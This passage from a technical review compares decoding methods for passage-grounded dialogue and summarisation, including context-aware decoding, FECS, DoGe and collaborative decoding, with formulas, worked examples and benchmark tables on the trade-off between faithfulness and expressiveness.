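| Mistral-7B | +1.0 | +5.5 | −2.8 |
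| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | +5.0 | −2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.6 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.7 | +4.5 | −0.3 |

With sampling, Qwen2.5-14B gained as much creativity as Llama2-7B and lost almost no faithfulness. A stronger model probably gives less probability to wrong tokens, so choosing tokens at random reduces faithfulness less. However, sampling had little effect on the diversity of Qwen2.5-14B's output, perhaps because one next token was usually much more likely than the others. All six models are small by current standards, so Llama2-7B's large loss of faithfulness is a poor guide to newer systems.

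More copying doesn't always make answers more faithful. With Qwen2.5-14B, CAD lowered all three expressiveness scores but left judged faithfulness at 91.9 per cent, the same as greedy decoding. Only BERT-Precision, which is higher when the wording is similar, rose noticeably.

Some of the conflict between faithfulness and expressiveness comes from how they are measured. A word-for-word copy gets the maximum BERT-Precision score, while long copied runs lower the creativity score. Across the ten decoding methods that Yang and colleagues compared with CoDe on Llama2-7B, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.86. But HalluJudge, which is meant to check content rather than wording, ranks the ten methods in the same order as BERT-Precision. The choice of measures therefore can't explain the whole conflict unless HalluJudge also gives higher scores to copied text.

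The choice of decoder also explains part of the trade-off. DoLa, which compares predictions from the model's later and earlier layers, beat greedy decoding on diversity, creativity and all three faithfulness measures in the same test, though its coherence was about a point lower. These gains were small, but they would not occur if the trade-off were strict. Beam search is a less convincing exception. In the 2024 paper, it beat greedy decoding on FaithDial in both distinct-2 (40.0 against 39.0) and FaithCritic (46.2 against 36.5). But in the 2025 paper, it lowered the creativity score from 30.0 to 25.6, so some of its faithfulness probably came from copying, which distinct-n doesn't penalise.

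Human judgments suggest a milder conflict than automatic scores do. Chawla and colleagues tested a T5 model with control codes that encourage faithfulness. Both measures in this table run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Attribution, automatic | Specificity, automatic | Attribution, human | Specificity, human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain T5 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| T5 with control codes | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

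Attribution, meaning faithfulness to the passage, rose 22 points on automatic measures but only 3 points when people judged the replies, a gain within the margin of error. Specificity fell 9 points on automatic measures and 4 points in the human judgments.

Replies written by people also scored lower on the automatic measures than those of every trained system. Their low attribution scores are partly fair, because many human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia contain unsupported remarks. But the human replies scored only 0.30 for specificity, well below plain T5, even though their writers were taking part in the conversation. Chawla and colleagues suspect that the measures don't capture the richer and more varied sentences that people write.

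Optimising for such scores can make replies worse. Chawla and colleagues had a model write a plan for each reply, such as a list of keywords, and a second model edit the plan to raise the automatic scores. After nine rounds of editing, the combined automatic score for keyword plans rose from 0.455 to 0.479, but the human score fell from 0.822 to 0.811. In one case, a reply about iguanas lost both its admission of uncertainty and the word "iguanas", and became "yes they can range in length including their tail".

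The strongest evidence that faithfulness and expressiveness don't inherently conflict is that people wrote thousands of replies with both qualities for FaithDial, and models can produce them at least some of the time. Ladhak and colleagues took four summaries of each Gigaword article, one from each version of BART, and used human labels to pick the most faithful, preferring the one that copied least. The chosen summaries were 98.0 per cent faithful with a coverage of only 63.6 per cent, better on both counts than the model trained on all examples. The 98.0 figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same labels to choose the summaries and to score them.

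Models fairly often write summaries that reword the source faithfully, but finding them is much harder without human labels. A trained selector reached 84.2 per cent faithfulness at a coverage of 64.6 per cent. This is about 2.5 points above the curve for that amount of copying, so the selector improved the trade-off, but it recovered only a small part of the possible gain.

The conflict is harder to resolve when the passage doesn't fit the conversation. In one of Yang and colleagues' dialogues, a user mentions volunteering at a nursing home, and the passage describes short rehabilitative stays after surgery, illness or injury. Nucleus sampling produced a friendly remark that used nothing from the passage. CoDe produced a reply suggesting that the user could assist people who need therapy during their recovery. This reply connects the passage to the user smoothly, but the passage doesn't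 mention volunteers. A careful writer could acknowledge the volunteering and then state the fact about short stays, but the transition would be less natural.

### Why fluency is useful and risky

A faithful reply is of little use if it doesn't address what the user asked. Chawla and colleagues see this as the main difference between a dialogue system and a search engine, which can return a relevant document and leave the user to find the answer.

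But people also tend to believe a fluent reply more readily, whether or not it is true. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes a study by the university's communication scientists in which users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt system that gave correct answers. Because the two systems differed in both style and accuracy, the result doesn't show how much style matters on its own.

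Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar isolated the effect of conversational style in an experiment with 477 people, reported in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). Participants tried what they thought was a new health assistant, which gave all of them false information in either a more or a less conversational manner. Those who got the more conversational version were more likely to find the information credible, even when it was as absurd as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy.

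An invented fact may therefore do more harm in an expressive reply than in a stilted one. Top-k sampling made Llama2-7B's replies more varied but less faithful, and if readers respond as they did in this experiment, they may also believe more of the errors. Averaging faithfulness and expressiveness scores hides this problem, because a gain in one score can offset a loss in the other.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make users more sceptical. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, some could click if they wished, and the rest had no such option. The icon alone didn't lower trust. Trust fell only among participants who clicked to check, and nearly half of those who had the option did so. Where checking was voluntary, the people who clicked may already have been more suspicious, so the button may not explain all of the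 difference.

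## Context-aware decoding: contrasting predictions with and without the passage

Context-aware decoding (CAD) boosts the tokens that the passage makes more likely, which keeps a model's output closer to the passage without retraining the model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Trusting Your Evidence*, and many later methods vary its formula.

### From mutual information to CAD

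Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly two events go together. For a passage c and a token y, it compares the probability of both occurring with the probability they would have if they were independent:

PMI(c, y) = log [p(c, y) / (p(c) p(y))] = log [p(y | c) / p(y)].

The second form follows because p(c, y) equals p(c) times p(y | c). When a model writes an answer, these probabilities also depend on the question and the answer so far. A token's PMI is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the passage to its probability without it.

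CAD multiplies the with-passage probability by that ratio, raised to a power α that sets the strength:

p_CAD(y) ∝ p_with(y) · [p_with(y) / p_without(y)]^α.

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to sum to one. In terms of the logits z, the same rule is

p_CAD = softmax[(1 + α) z_with − α z_without].

The two forms agree because the logarithm of a probability is the token's logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, and subtracting such a constant doesn't change the softmax output. CAD is the same as ordinary decoding when α = 0 or when the passage doesn't change the model's prediction for the next token. Greedy decoding or any sampling method can pick a token from the adjusted probabilities.

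Shi and colleagues illustrate the method with a passage stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many World Cups Argentina has won, LLaMA still answers "Two", partly because its training data is out of date. The probabilities below are invented, and "anything else" stands for a single token.

| Next token | Without passage | With passage | Ratio | Score at α = 1 | CAD probability |
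| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| two | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.155 |
| three | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 1.60 | 0.795 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

The passage quadruples the probability of "three" to 0.40, but "two" is still more likely. CAD multiplies 0.40 by this ratio of 4, which gives "three" a probability of about 0.80 after rescaling.

CAD works here only because the passage had already moved the model towards the right answer. If the model misreads the passage and raises the probability of a wrong date, CAD amplifies the error.

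### Earlier versions of the contrast

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) used a similar subtraction for almost the opposite purpose in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. Chatbots of the time often replied "I don't know", which fits almost any message. The researchers scored each reply by its log-probability given the user's message, minus its weighted log-probability without the message. This favours replies specific to the message, and on film dialogue it raised distinct-2 from 1.4 to 6.6 per cent.

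CAD lowered diversity in Yang and colleagues' tests, although its arithmetic is nearly the same as that of the method that removes the user's message from the second prediction. This is probably because the two methods remove different text. Removing the user's message favours words that respond to the user. CAD keeps the conversation in both prompts and removes only the passage, so it favours words from the passage.

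The 2015 paper also warns that the subtraction penalises fluent text along with generic text, which can make replies ungrammatical. To prevent this, its method penalises only the first few words of a reply and adds a term for length, neither of which CAD does.

Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) applied the subtraction to hallucination in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, a year before CAD. They found that summarisation models were more uncertain, on average, at the first token of a hallucination than at supported tokens. Their method therefore subtracts the term computed without the article only when the entropy of the model's prediction exceeds a threshold.

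Switching to the PMI score at every step lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a human-written summary, by 3.13 per cent. The selective version lowered it by only 0.977 per cent. But the evidence that the method reduced hallucination was mixed. One automatic classifier rated the new summaries as slightly more factual, and another rated them as less factual. One summary written with the method stated that a crash had killed a couple, when it had killed one man.

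CAD removes the entropy threshold and applies the contrast at every step. It also uses one model for both predictions, whereas van der Poel and colleagues trained a separate language model for the prediction without the article.

### The original question-answering results

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on eight models from the OPT, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 families. These models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. For questions, the researchers set α to 1 and used greedy decoding both with and without CAD. On MemoTrap, the instruction that names the final word took the place of the passage. The scores are percentages of answers that exactly match the expected one:

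| Model | NQ-Swap | With CAD | Natural Questions | With CAD | MemoTrap | With CAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT 30B | 14.7 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 35.5 | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 16.1 | 36.8 | 22.8 | 32.1 | 37.1 | 57.3 |
| LLaMA 30B | 9.6 | 37.7 | 23.8 | 34.0 | 25.8 | 50.6 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 88.7 |

CAD almost quadrupled LLaMA-30B's score on NQ-Swap, but FLAN-T5 11B gained only 4.1 points. FLAN-T5 is the only instruction-tuned family in the test, and it already followed most of the altered passages. Its training data also included Natural Questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

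Overriding memory can't be the whole reason for LLaMA's improvement, because its score also rose by 10 points on the unaltered passages. Before CAD, it gave the expected answer to fewer than a quarter of those questions, even though the right passage was in the prompt. It may often have failed to use the passage, or answered in a form that an exact-match test rejects.

Shi and colleagues tested OPT models of seven sizes and concluded that CAD helps larger models more when the passage conflicts with the model's prior knowledge. The full results only partly support this. On NQ-Swap, the gain was larger for LLaMA-30B than for LLaMA-13B (28.1 against 25.0 points), but smaller for OPT-30B than for OPT-13B (14.3 against 18.1).

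In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) tested CAD on six instruction-tuned models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They scored NQ-Swap with F1, which here gives partial credit for words shared with the expected answer. CAD raised the average from 56.9 to 62.4. The gain was 12.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. Mistral-7B gained 9.8 points, though some of that may only reflect CAD shortening the model's answers, which are often full sentences.

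In these tests, CAD's second prompt omits both the passage and the instruction to use it. To separate the two effects, Lee and colleagues kept the instruction but replaced the passage with an unrelated one. This alone accounted for a median of 85 per cent of the fall in the log-probability of the model's answer caused by removing both, so the contrast mostly reflects the passage.

### Better-supported summaries, at some cost

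For summaries, Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5 and used nucleus sampling. All eight models improved on every measure. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, LLaMA-30B's ROUGE-L score rose from 25.8 to 31.8. Its score on FactKB, a classifier that predicts whether a summary is consistent with the article, rose from 76.8 to 87.8. On XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, its FactKB score rose from 47.7 to 66.4.

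Some of this gain may come from less random sampling. When the model's prediction without the article is nearly flat, dividing by it has little effect. That leaves the probability with the article raised to the power 1.5, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.67. Shi and colleagues did not compare CAD with sampling at a lower temperature. Lee and colleagues found that lowering the temperature alone raised F1 on NQ-Swap by just 0.3 points, but answers there are only a few words long, so they have fewer chances for random errors than summaries do.

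Xu (2023) repeated the news experiments in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*. Xu used a partly different set of eight models and added two datasets in which the summary must answer a query. Debatepedia has questions from debates, and PubMedQA has biomedical ones. These are averages over the eight models:

| Dataset | ROUGE-L, no CAD | ROUGE-L, α = 0.5 | FactKB, no CAD | FactKB, α = 0.5 |
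| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 25.8 | 27.3 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| XSum | 19.7 | 19.4 | 50.1 | 58.1 |
| Debatepedia | 13.8 | 13.0 | 32.7 | 38.7 |
| PubMedQA | 24.0 | 23.1 | 89.1 | 93.3 |

Average FactKB scores rose on all four datasets, but average ROUGE-L rose only on CNN/Daily Mail. Some individual losses were larger than the averages show. In Xu's main comparison, with α at 0.3, all four instruction-tuned models lost ROUGE-L on both query-focused datasets. FLAN-T5 11B lost the most, falling from 18.6 to 14.5 on Debatepedia. Xu describes the overlap with human summaries as mostly retained, which is fair for the averages but not for FLAN-T5 11B.

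Xu suggests that the human summaries in the query-focused datasets reword their sources heavily, so a method that pulls the model's output towards the source moves it away from those summaries. This would fit other summarisation research that links faithfulness to copying, but Xu did not measure copying. A lower ROUGE-L score could also mean the model's summaries were worse in some other way.

CAD is slower too, because the model has to make two predictions for every token. On Xu's hardware, the time per token rose from 0.042 to 0.077 seconds. Running both predictions at once would save time but use more memory.

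### Averaging the predictions or going past the passage

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) place CAD in a more general family of methods in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*. A single number, τ, controls how the two predictions combine:

p_τ(y) ∝ p_without(y)^(1 − τ) · p_with(y)^τ.

At τ = 0 the passage has no influence, and τ = 1 is ordinary decoding with the passage. Values in between give a weighted geometric average of the two predictions. Above 1, the exponent on the without-passage probability is negative, so the result moves beyond the prediction made with the passage, further from the prediction made without it. CAD with strength α is the case τ = 1 + α.

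The World Cup example gives these probabilities:

| τ | two | three | anything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no passage) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 1 (ordinary decoding) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 (CAD, α = 0.5) | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 2 (CAD, α = 1) | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The point at which the answer flips depends on the log-odds of "three" against "two", the logarithm of one probability divided by the other. Without the passage, this is ln(0.1/0.8) = −2.08. With the passage, it is ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. The log-odds change along a straight line as τ increases:

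log-odds at τ = (1 − τ)(−2.08) + τ(−0.22).

This reaches zero at τ = 2.08/(2.08 − 0.22), or about 1.12. Below that value "two" still leads, so no geometric average can correct the answer. An ordinary weighted average can't either, because "two" leads in both predictions.

By the same algebra, if one token ranks above another both with and without the passage, CAD reverses their order when the passage shrinks the leading token's advantage, measured in log-odds, to less than α/(1 + α) of its original size. This threshold is a half at α = 1 and a third at α = 0.5. In the example, the advantage shrinks from 2.08 to 0.22, about a ninth of its original size, so either value of α reverses the order.

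Jiang and colleagues also analyse what they call correction, in which the model ranks the wrong token ahead without the passage and the right one ahead with it. The switch to the right token then happens below τ = 1, so ordinary greedy decoding already picks it. CAD can correct a greedy choice only in cases like the World Cup example, where the passage has strengthened the right token without putting it first.

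### Why CAD penalises words the model would have used anyway

The rule does not depend on which token is right, so a correct or natural word that ranks first both with and without the passage can still lose first place if the passage narrows its lead.

Suppose a reply about the World Cup could begin with "They" or "Argentina". "They" has a probability of 0.60 with or without the passage. The probability of "Argentina", the first word of the passage, rises from 0.05 without the passage to 0.30 with it. At α = 1, "They" scores 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 and "Argentina" scores 0.30 × 6 = 1.80. Greedy decoding with context-aware decoding therefore chooses "Argentina", although a reply that begins with "They" could be just as faithful.

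CAD boosts the passage's own wording because the model would rarely produce it without the passage. Conversational words, pronouns and common verbs are often about as likely either way, so CAD doesn't boost them. Because this happens at every step, the answer can end up reciting the passage, as in CAD's reply about Madonna's albums.

In the same way, CAD can suppress facts that the model already knows. In an example from Lee and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B was asked what year the US hockey team won the Olympics and given a passage that lists gold medals in 1960 and 1980. It answered "1960" under ordinary sampling but "not provided" with CAD. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Accept or Repair* that, on ordinary passages, CAD harms answers that the passage supports, especially when the model was already confident of them without the passage.

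The penalty is more severe in methods that use only the difference between two predictions. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) describe the problem in *Contrastive Decoding*, which compares a large model with a small one. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of almost 0.99. The difference between their log-probabilities is close to zero, so "orn" scores lower than bad alternatives.

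CAD largely avoids this because its formula still includes the with-passage probability. Suppose "orn" has a probability of 0.99 in both predictions, while the passage raises a rival from 0.001 to 0.01. At α = 1, their CAD scores are 0.99 and 0.10, so "orn" loses some probability but still ranks first by a wide margin. The words most at risk of being displaced are those with several reasonable alternatives, such as the opening words of a reply.

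### Answers that run on or stop short

A model ends its answer by choosing a special stop token, so CAD can also change the answer's length. Suppose the model has just written "three". Without the passage, it assigns a probability of 0.8 to stopping and 0.2 to continuing. With the passage, these become 0.6 and 0.4, because the three years given in the text are a natural continuation.

Greedy decoding stops with or without the passage. But at α = 1, stopping scores 0.6²/0.8 = 0.45 and continuing scores 0.4²/0.2 = 0.80, so the answer continues. The opposite happens when the passage makes stopping relatively more likely. The shift grows in proportion to α, without limit.

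At τ = 2, which is CAD at α = 1, Jiang and colleagues found some answers that copied too much of the passage and others that were cut short. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama3-8B answered "Sudan" at τ = 0.75, but at τ = 2 it copied the passage's sentence about Sudan, including an estimate of the number of pyramids. At the same setting, Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander".

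The paper attributes the short answers to the model's high probability of stopping when it doesn't have the passage. But by the paper's own formula, a high probability without the passage makes a token less likely when τ is above 1. More likely, the model would have written "shark" after "Greenland" even without the passage, so the formula lowers its score. If "shark" has probability 0.9 without the passage and 0.6 with it, and stopping has the rest, then at α = 1 "shark" scores 0.4 and stopping scores 1.6.

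These effects can outweigh any benefit from following the passage more closely. Jiang and colleagues asked each model questions without a passage, kept facts that it consistently got wrong, and then supplied a correct passage. The table shows the percentage of exact matches on 400 such questions per model:

| Model | Greedy | CAD, α = 0.25 | CAD, α = 0.5 | CAD, α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
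| Llama3-8B | 59.5 | 44.5 | 33.0 | 21.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3 | 90.8 | 87.0 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 | 77.5 | 58.5 | 25.8 |
| Llama2-13B | 86.5 | 85.3 | 80.3 | 66.0 |

CAD did poorly here even though the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong, which should favour it. Three of the four models already answered at least 86 per cent of the questions correctly with greedy decoding, so CAD had few errors to correct and many good answers to spoil. The scores exaggerate the loss of faithfulness, since exact match counts a long answer about Sudan as wrong even though it is correct. F1, which gives such answers partial credit, still fell from 70.8 to 41.1 for Llama3-8B at α = 1.

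Mistral-7B had a different problem at τ = 2, where some of its answers became rows of underscores or scraps of website boilerplate. Such tokens are very unlikely in both predictions, but dividing one tiny probability by another can give a huge ratio. In an example from Li, Holtzman and colleagues, their two models give the token "NetMessage" probabilities of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, a ratio of 37,500. With these probabilities, CAD would give the token a score of only about 0.0001 at α = 1, but about 4.2 at α = 2, which is higher than the score of a near-certain word that is equally likely in both predictions.

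Their remedy is a plausibility constraint. Before comparing the predictions, the program discards every token whose probability under the large model is less than a tenth of the top token's. When the large model is nearly certain of a token, only that token remains, so the constraint also preserves endings such as "orn". The CAD formula has no such constraint. Adding one would remove most of the underscores and boilerplate, but it would not fix the length of answers, because in the examples above, stopping and continuing are both plausible enough to pass.

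## Collaborative decoding: blending the two predictions and reranking tokens

Context-aware decoding pushes every token towards the passage, whether the token states a fact or only affects the style. Collaborative decoding (CoDe) is meant to leave the model more freedom over style. It mixes the predictions made with and without the passage, then reranks the most likely tokens by how closely they match the passage. Three earlier methods were also designed to produce accurate, varied text, and CoDe reuses parts of two of them, FECS and DoGe.

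### Reducing randomness within a sentence

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, argue that random sampling does more harm late in a sentence than early in it. "Samuel Witwer's father is" makes no false claim yet. The error comes when the model adds "a Lutheran minister". Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks the nucleus as the sentence goes on. The threshold for the t-th token of a sentence is

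p_t = max(ω, p · λ^(t − 1)).

With p and λ at 0.9 and a floor ω of 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards. It returns to 0.9 after each full stop.

In the tests, a model with 1.3 billion parameters continued factual sentences without a source passage, and a program checked the names in its text against the relevant Wikipedia article.

| Method | Names not in the article (%) | Distinct-4 | Repetition (%) |
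| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 39.9 | 0.05 | 33.1 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4 | 0.88 | 0.2 |
| Factual-nucleus, floor 0.7 | 46.2 | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| Factual-nucleus, floor 0.3 | 42.1 | 0.55 | 7.1 |

With the lower floor, the method made almost as few errors as greedy decoding and produced far more varied text. Lowering p alone also reduces errors, but Lee and colleagues found that factual-nucleus sampling made fewer at the same level of diversity.

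Position is only a rough guide to where the facts are. The sentence "In 1986, Madonna released *True Blue*" has its date near the start, where the sampling is most random. *Odysseus Navigates the Sirens’ Song* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the differences between the predictions of the model's layers to decide which steps depend on knowledge.

Factual-nucleus sampling did less well when Yang and colleagues tested it with a passage. On FaithDial, HalluJudge rated 82.0 per cent of the method's replies as faithful, compared with 79.7 per cent for nucleus sampling and 86.9 per cent for greedy decoding. But the team used the floor of 0.7, which the threshold falls to by the fourth token, so most of each sentence came from fairly loose sampling. A lower floor would probably have narrowed the gap with greedy decoding.

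### Rewarding resemblance to the source

Contrastive search, an earlier method, considers the few most likely tokens and penalises any that resemble the text already written. This reduces repetition. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fidelity-Enriched Contrastive Search*, added a reward for resembling the source. Their method, FECS, picks the candidate with the highest value of

(1 − α − β) · probability − α · similarity to the text so far + β · similarity to the source.

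Each similarity is the closest match between the model's internal vector for the candidate and its vectors for the tokens of the other text. The researchers used four candidates and set α and β to 0.3.

One example is a news article about a young footballer on trial with West Ham. Contrastive search wrote that he had impressed "at Upton Park", which the article does not support. It had already used the name "West Ham", so the penalty made the name less likely to be repeated. FECS wrote "at West Ham".

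On news summaries by a model with 6.7 billion parameters, FECS raised a question-answering measure of faithfulness from 40.8 to 52.0. Diversity, which here measures how little the text repeats itself, fell only from 94.2 to 93.2. FECS uses a weaker repetition penalty than contrastive search, but this explains little of the gain, because removing the penalty raised faithfulness only to 42.5. Across 60 pairs of summaries, human judges also gave FECS more than twice as many votes for faithfulness as contrastive search.

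The results for dialogue were more mixed. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, faithfulness rose from 25.4 to 32.1, but diversity fell from 86.8 to 56.5. With a 6-billion-parameter model, diversity fell by only about 3 points.

FECS does nothing to prevent copying, since a token copied from the source usually earns a high reward. In Yang and colleagues' tests on FaithDial, it was more faithful than greedy decoding but had a lower creativity score (28.0 against 30.0). In the group's 2024 tests, GPT-4 also rated FECS replies as less natural than those from greedy decoding (1.82 against 2.27 out of 3).

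### Switching between memory and the passage

Yang and colleagues introduced DoGe, short for dynamic source-grounded decoding, in 2024. At each token it chooses between the two predictions according to the model's confidence:

confidence = √(p_max / (H + 1)),

where p_max is the highest probability in the prediction and H is its entropy in bits. DoGe ignores the passage if the model is confident enough without it, or if adding the passage lowers confidence. It then draws the token by nucleus sampling from the without-passage prediction. Otherwise it takes the four leading tokens of the with-passage prediction and reranks them much as FECS does, but also rewards attention to the passage.

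The rule assumes that a passage that lowers the model's confidence is irrelevant to the current token. This fails in the World Cup example from the discussion of CAD, where the passage implies that Argentina has won three times but the model remembers two:

| Next token | Without passage | With passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| two | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| three | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 |
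| DoGe confidence | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The passage lowers confidence because it casts doubt on a wrong answer. DoGe would therefore ignore the passage and answer "two" at least 80 per cent of the time.

DoGe still did well on average. With Llama2-7B-chat on FaithDial, it scored 48.0 on FaithCritic, above beam search (46.2) and greedy decoding (36.5). Its distinct-2 was 47.5 per cent, compared with 43.5 for nucleus sampling and 39.0 for greedy decoding. But on Holl-E, a collection of conversations about films, beam search had a higher FaithCritic score than DoGe.

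The switch mainly added variety. Without it, DoGe always used the passage, and distinct-2 fell from 47.5 to 43.4 while the FaithCritic score barely changed. Most of the faithfulness came from reranking, since removing the reranking scores cut FaithCritic from 48.0 to 35.1.

### How CoDe blends the predictions

CoDe replaces DoGe's switch with a weighted average and involves no random sampling. It writes each token as follows:

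1. The model makes one prediction with the passage and one without it.
2. Each prediction gets a confidence score, C = √(p_max / H). A tiny constant added to H prevents division by zero.
3. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the predictions sets a multiplier, δ = 3 · exp(JSD).
4. The passage weight is w = δ · C_with / (C_without + δ · C_with).
5. The blended prediction is p(y) ∝ p_without(y)^(1 − w) · p_with(y)^w.
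6. The four most likely tokens in the blend go to a reranker, which picks the final token.

Step 5 is Jiang and colleagues' formula with w in place of τ. Because w lies between 0 and 1, the result is always between the two predictions, unlike in CAD.

The weight favours the passage. When both predictions are equally confident, w is 0.75 (δ = 3) if they are identical and 0.89 (δ ≈ 8.2) if they have no token in common. Yang and colleagues reason that a large divergence signals a conflict between the passage and the model's memory, so the passage should then count for more.

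Blending can prevent copying. Take again the choice of whether to open a reply about the World Cup with "They" or "Argentina", with new invented figures:

| First word | Without passage | With passage | Blend (w = 0.76) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Argentina | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| anything else | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Greedy decoding with the passage would choose "Argentina" and might then copy the rest of the sentence. The blend ranks "They" higher, which is the word the model would have produced in ordinary conversation.

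The same arithmetic can bring back a false memory, because the formula treats choices of style and fact the same way. Suppose the altered album passage dates *True Blue* to 1990. The model gives 1986 a probability of 0.999 from memory, but with the passage it gives 1990 a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding with the passage would choose 1990. In CoDe, the prediction from memory has a confidence of 9.4 and the prediction with the passage has 1.4. The passage weight falls to 0.49 despite the large divergence, and the blend gives 1986 a probability of 0.92.

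### Reranking the top four tokens

The reranker is meant to catch such errors. It gives each of the four candidates the score

0.4 · blended probability + 0.3 · (similarity + attention).

Similarity is the closest match between the candidate's internal vector and the vector of any passage token, as in FECS. Attention is the largest attention weight from the candidate to any passage token, across every layer and head. The paper illustrates this with a passage stating that Michael Jordan played 15 seasons. The blended prediction gives "14" a higher probability than "15", but "15" receives larger rewards and is selected.

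In the World Cup example, CoDe's formula gives a passage weight of 0.68, because the model is more confident without the passage. The table also shows results for two higher weights. The last column shows how much the summed rewards for "three" must exceed those for "two" to change the answer.

| Passage weight | two | three | Lead in rewards needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.68 (CoDe's formula) | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
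| 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 1.00 (no blending) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

"Two" leads at every blending weight, so only the reranker can correct the answer, and blending makes this harder. "Three" would need a reward lead of 0.46, which is possible but large, since each reward is at most 1. Such a lead is less likely here than in the Jordan example, because the Jordan passage contains the number 15, whereas the World Cup passage lists three years and never uses the word "three". A reward for resembling the passage helps little when the model has to count. In the album example, 1990 would need a lead of 1.13, which is probably out of reach.

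These examples show possible effects of the formula, but not how often they occur. On NQ-Swap, where the passages contradict what the model may have learned, Llama2-7B-chat answered 31.6 per cent of questions correctly with CoDe, 31.9 per cent with CAD and 26.3 per cent with greedy decoding. CoDe therefore strengthened the passage's answer more often than it suppressed it.

### Results

Yang and colleagues tested CoDe on three collections of dialogues based on passages. These were FaithDial, Wizard of Wikipedia and HalluDial, from which they took 3,000 of the samples labelled as free of hallucinations. They compared it with ten other decoding methods on Llama2-7B-chat, and with three of those on five more models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the Llama2-7B-chat results on FaithDial for a selection of methods:

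| Method | Diversity | Coherence | Creativity | Judged faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 31.4 | 57.3 | 30.0 | 86.9 |
| Beam search | 30.8 | 57.6 | 25.6 | 89.3 |
| Top-k sampling | 36.2 | 57.2 | 34.5 | 75.3 |
| Factual-nucleus | 34.1 | 57.3 | 32.9 | 82.0 |
| FECS | 32.8 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 88.1 |
| DoLa | 32.8 | 56.2 | 32.3 | 87.3 |
| CAD | 29.2 | 52.8 | 21.7 | 90.4 |
| CoDe | 35.6 | 57.6 | 29.9 | 90.8 |

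CoDe was about as faithful as CAD and almost as diverse as top-k sampling. No other method tested came close to that combination. Its replies also overlapped most with FaithDial's replies, which people wrote to be both faithful and conversational. CoDe's ROUGE-L was 29.3, compared with 28.2 for beam search and 27.1 for greedy decoding.

The paper's claim that CoDe consistently beats all ten methods on every measure of faithfulness is slightly too strong. CAD scores higher on BERT-Precision for Wizard of Wikipedia dialogues with familiar topics (65.6 against 65.0), and also with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on FaithDial. These losses matter little, however, because BERT-Precision rewards copied wording.

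CoDe also did well on non-conversational tasks. With Llama2-7B-chat, it had the highest accuracy on Natural Questions (34.5 per cent, compared with 34.2 for FECS and 34.0 for CAD). It led on the question-answering and summarisation parts of HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, again by small margins.

The annotators who rated CoDe as more faithful than its rivals also preferred it for creativity, choosing it 1.25 times as often as greedy decoding and 5.5 times as often as CAD. For naturalness, they chose it 1.5 times as often as greedy decoding and 1.9 times as often as nucleus sampling. Excluding ties, a ratio of 1.25 means CoDe won about 56 per cent of the comparisons, so its creativity advantage over greedy decoding is modest. The creativity criterion also favoured replies that invite the user to continue, and CoDe's showcased replies about Madonna and Jordan both end with a question.

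### What each part contributes

Yang and colleagues removed parts of CoDe one at a time and repeated the FaithDial test with Llama2-7B-chat. (The paper gives full CoDe a diversity of 35.2 here and 35.6 in the main results.)

| Version | Diversity | Creativity | Judged faithfulness |
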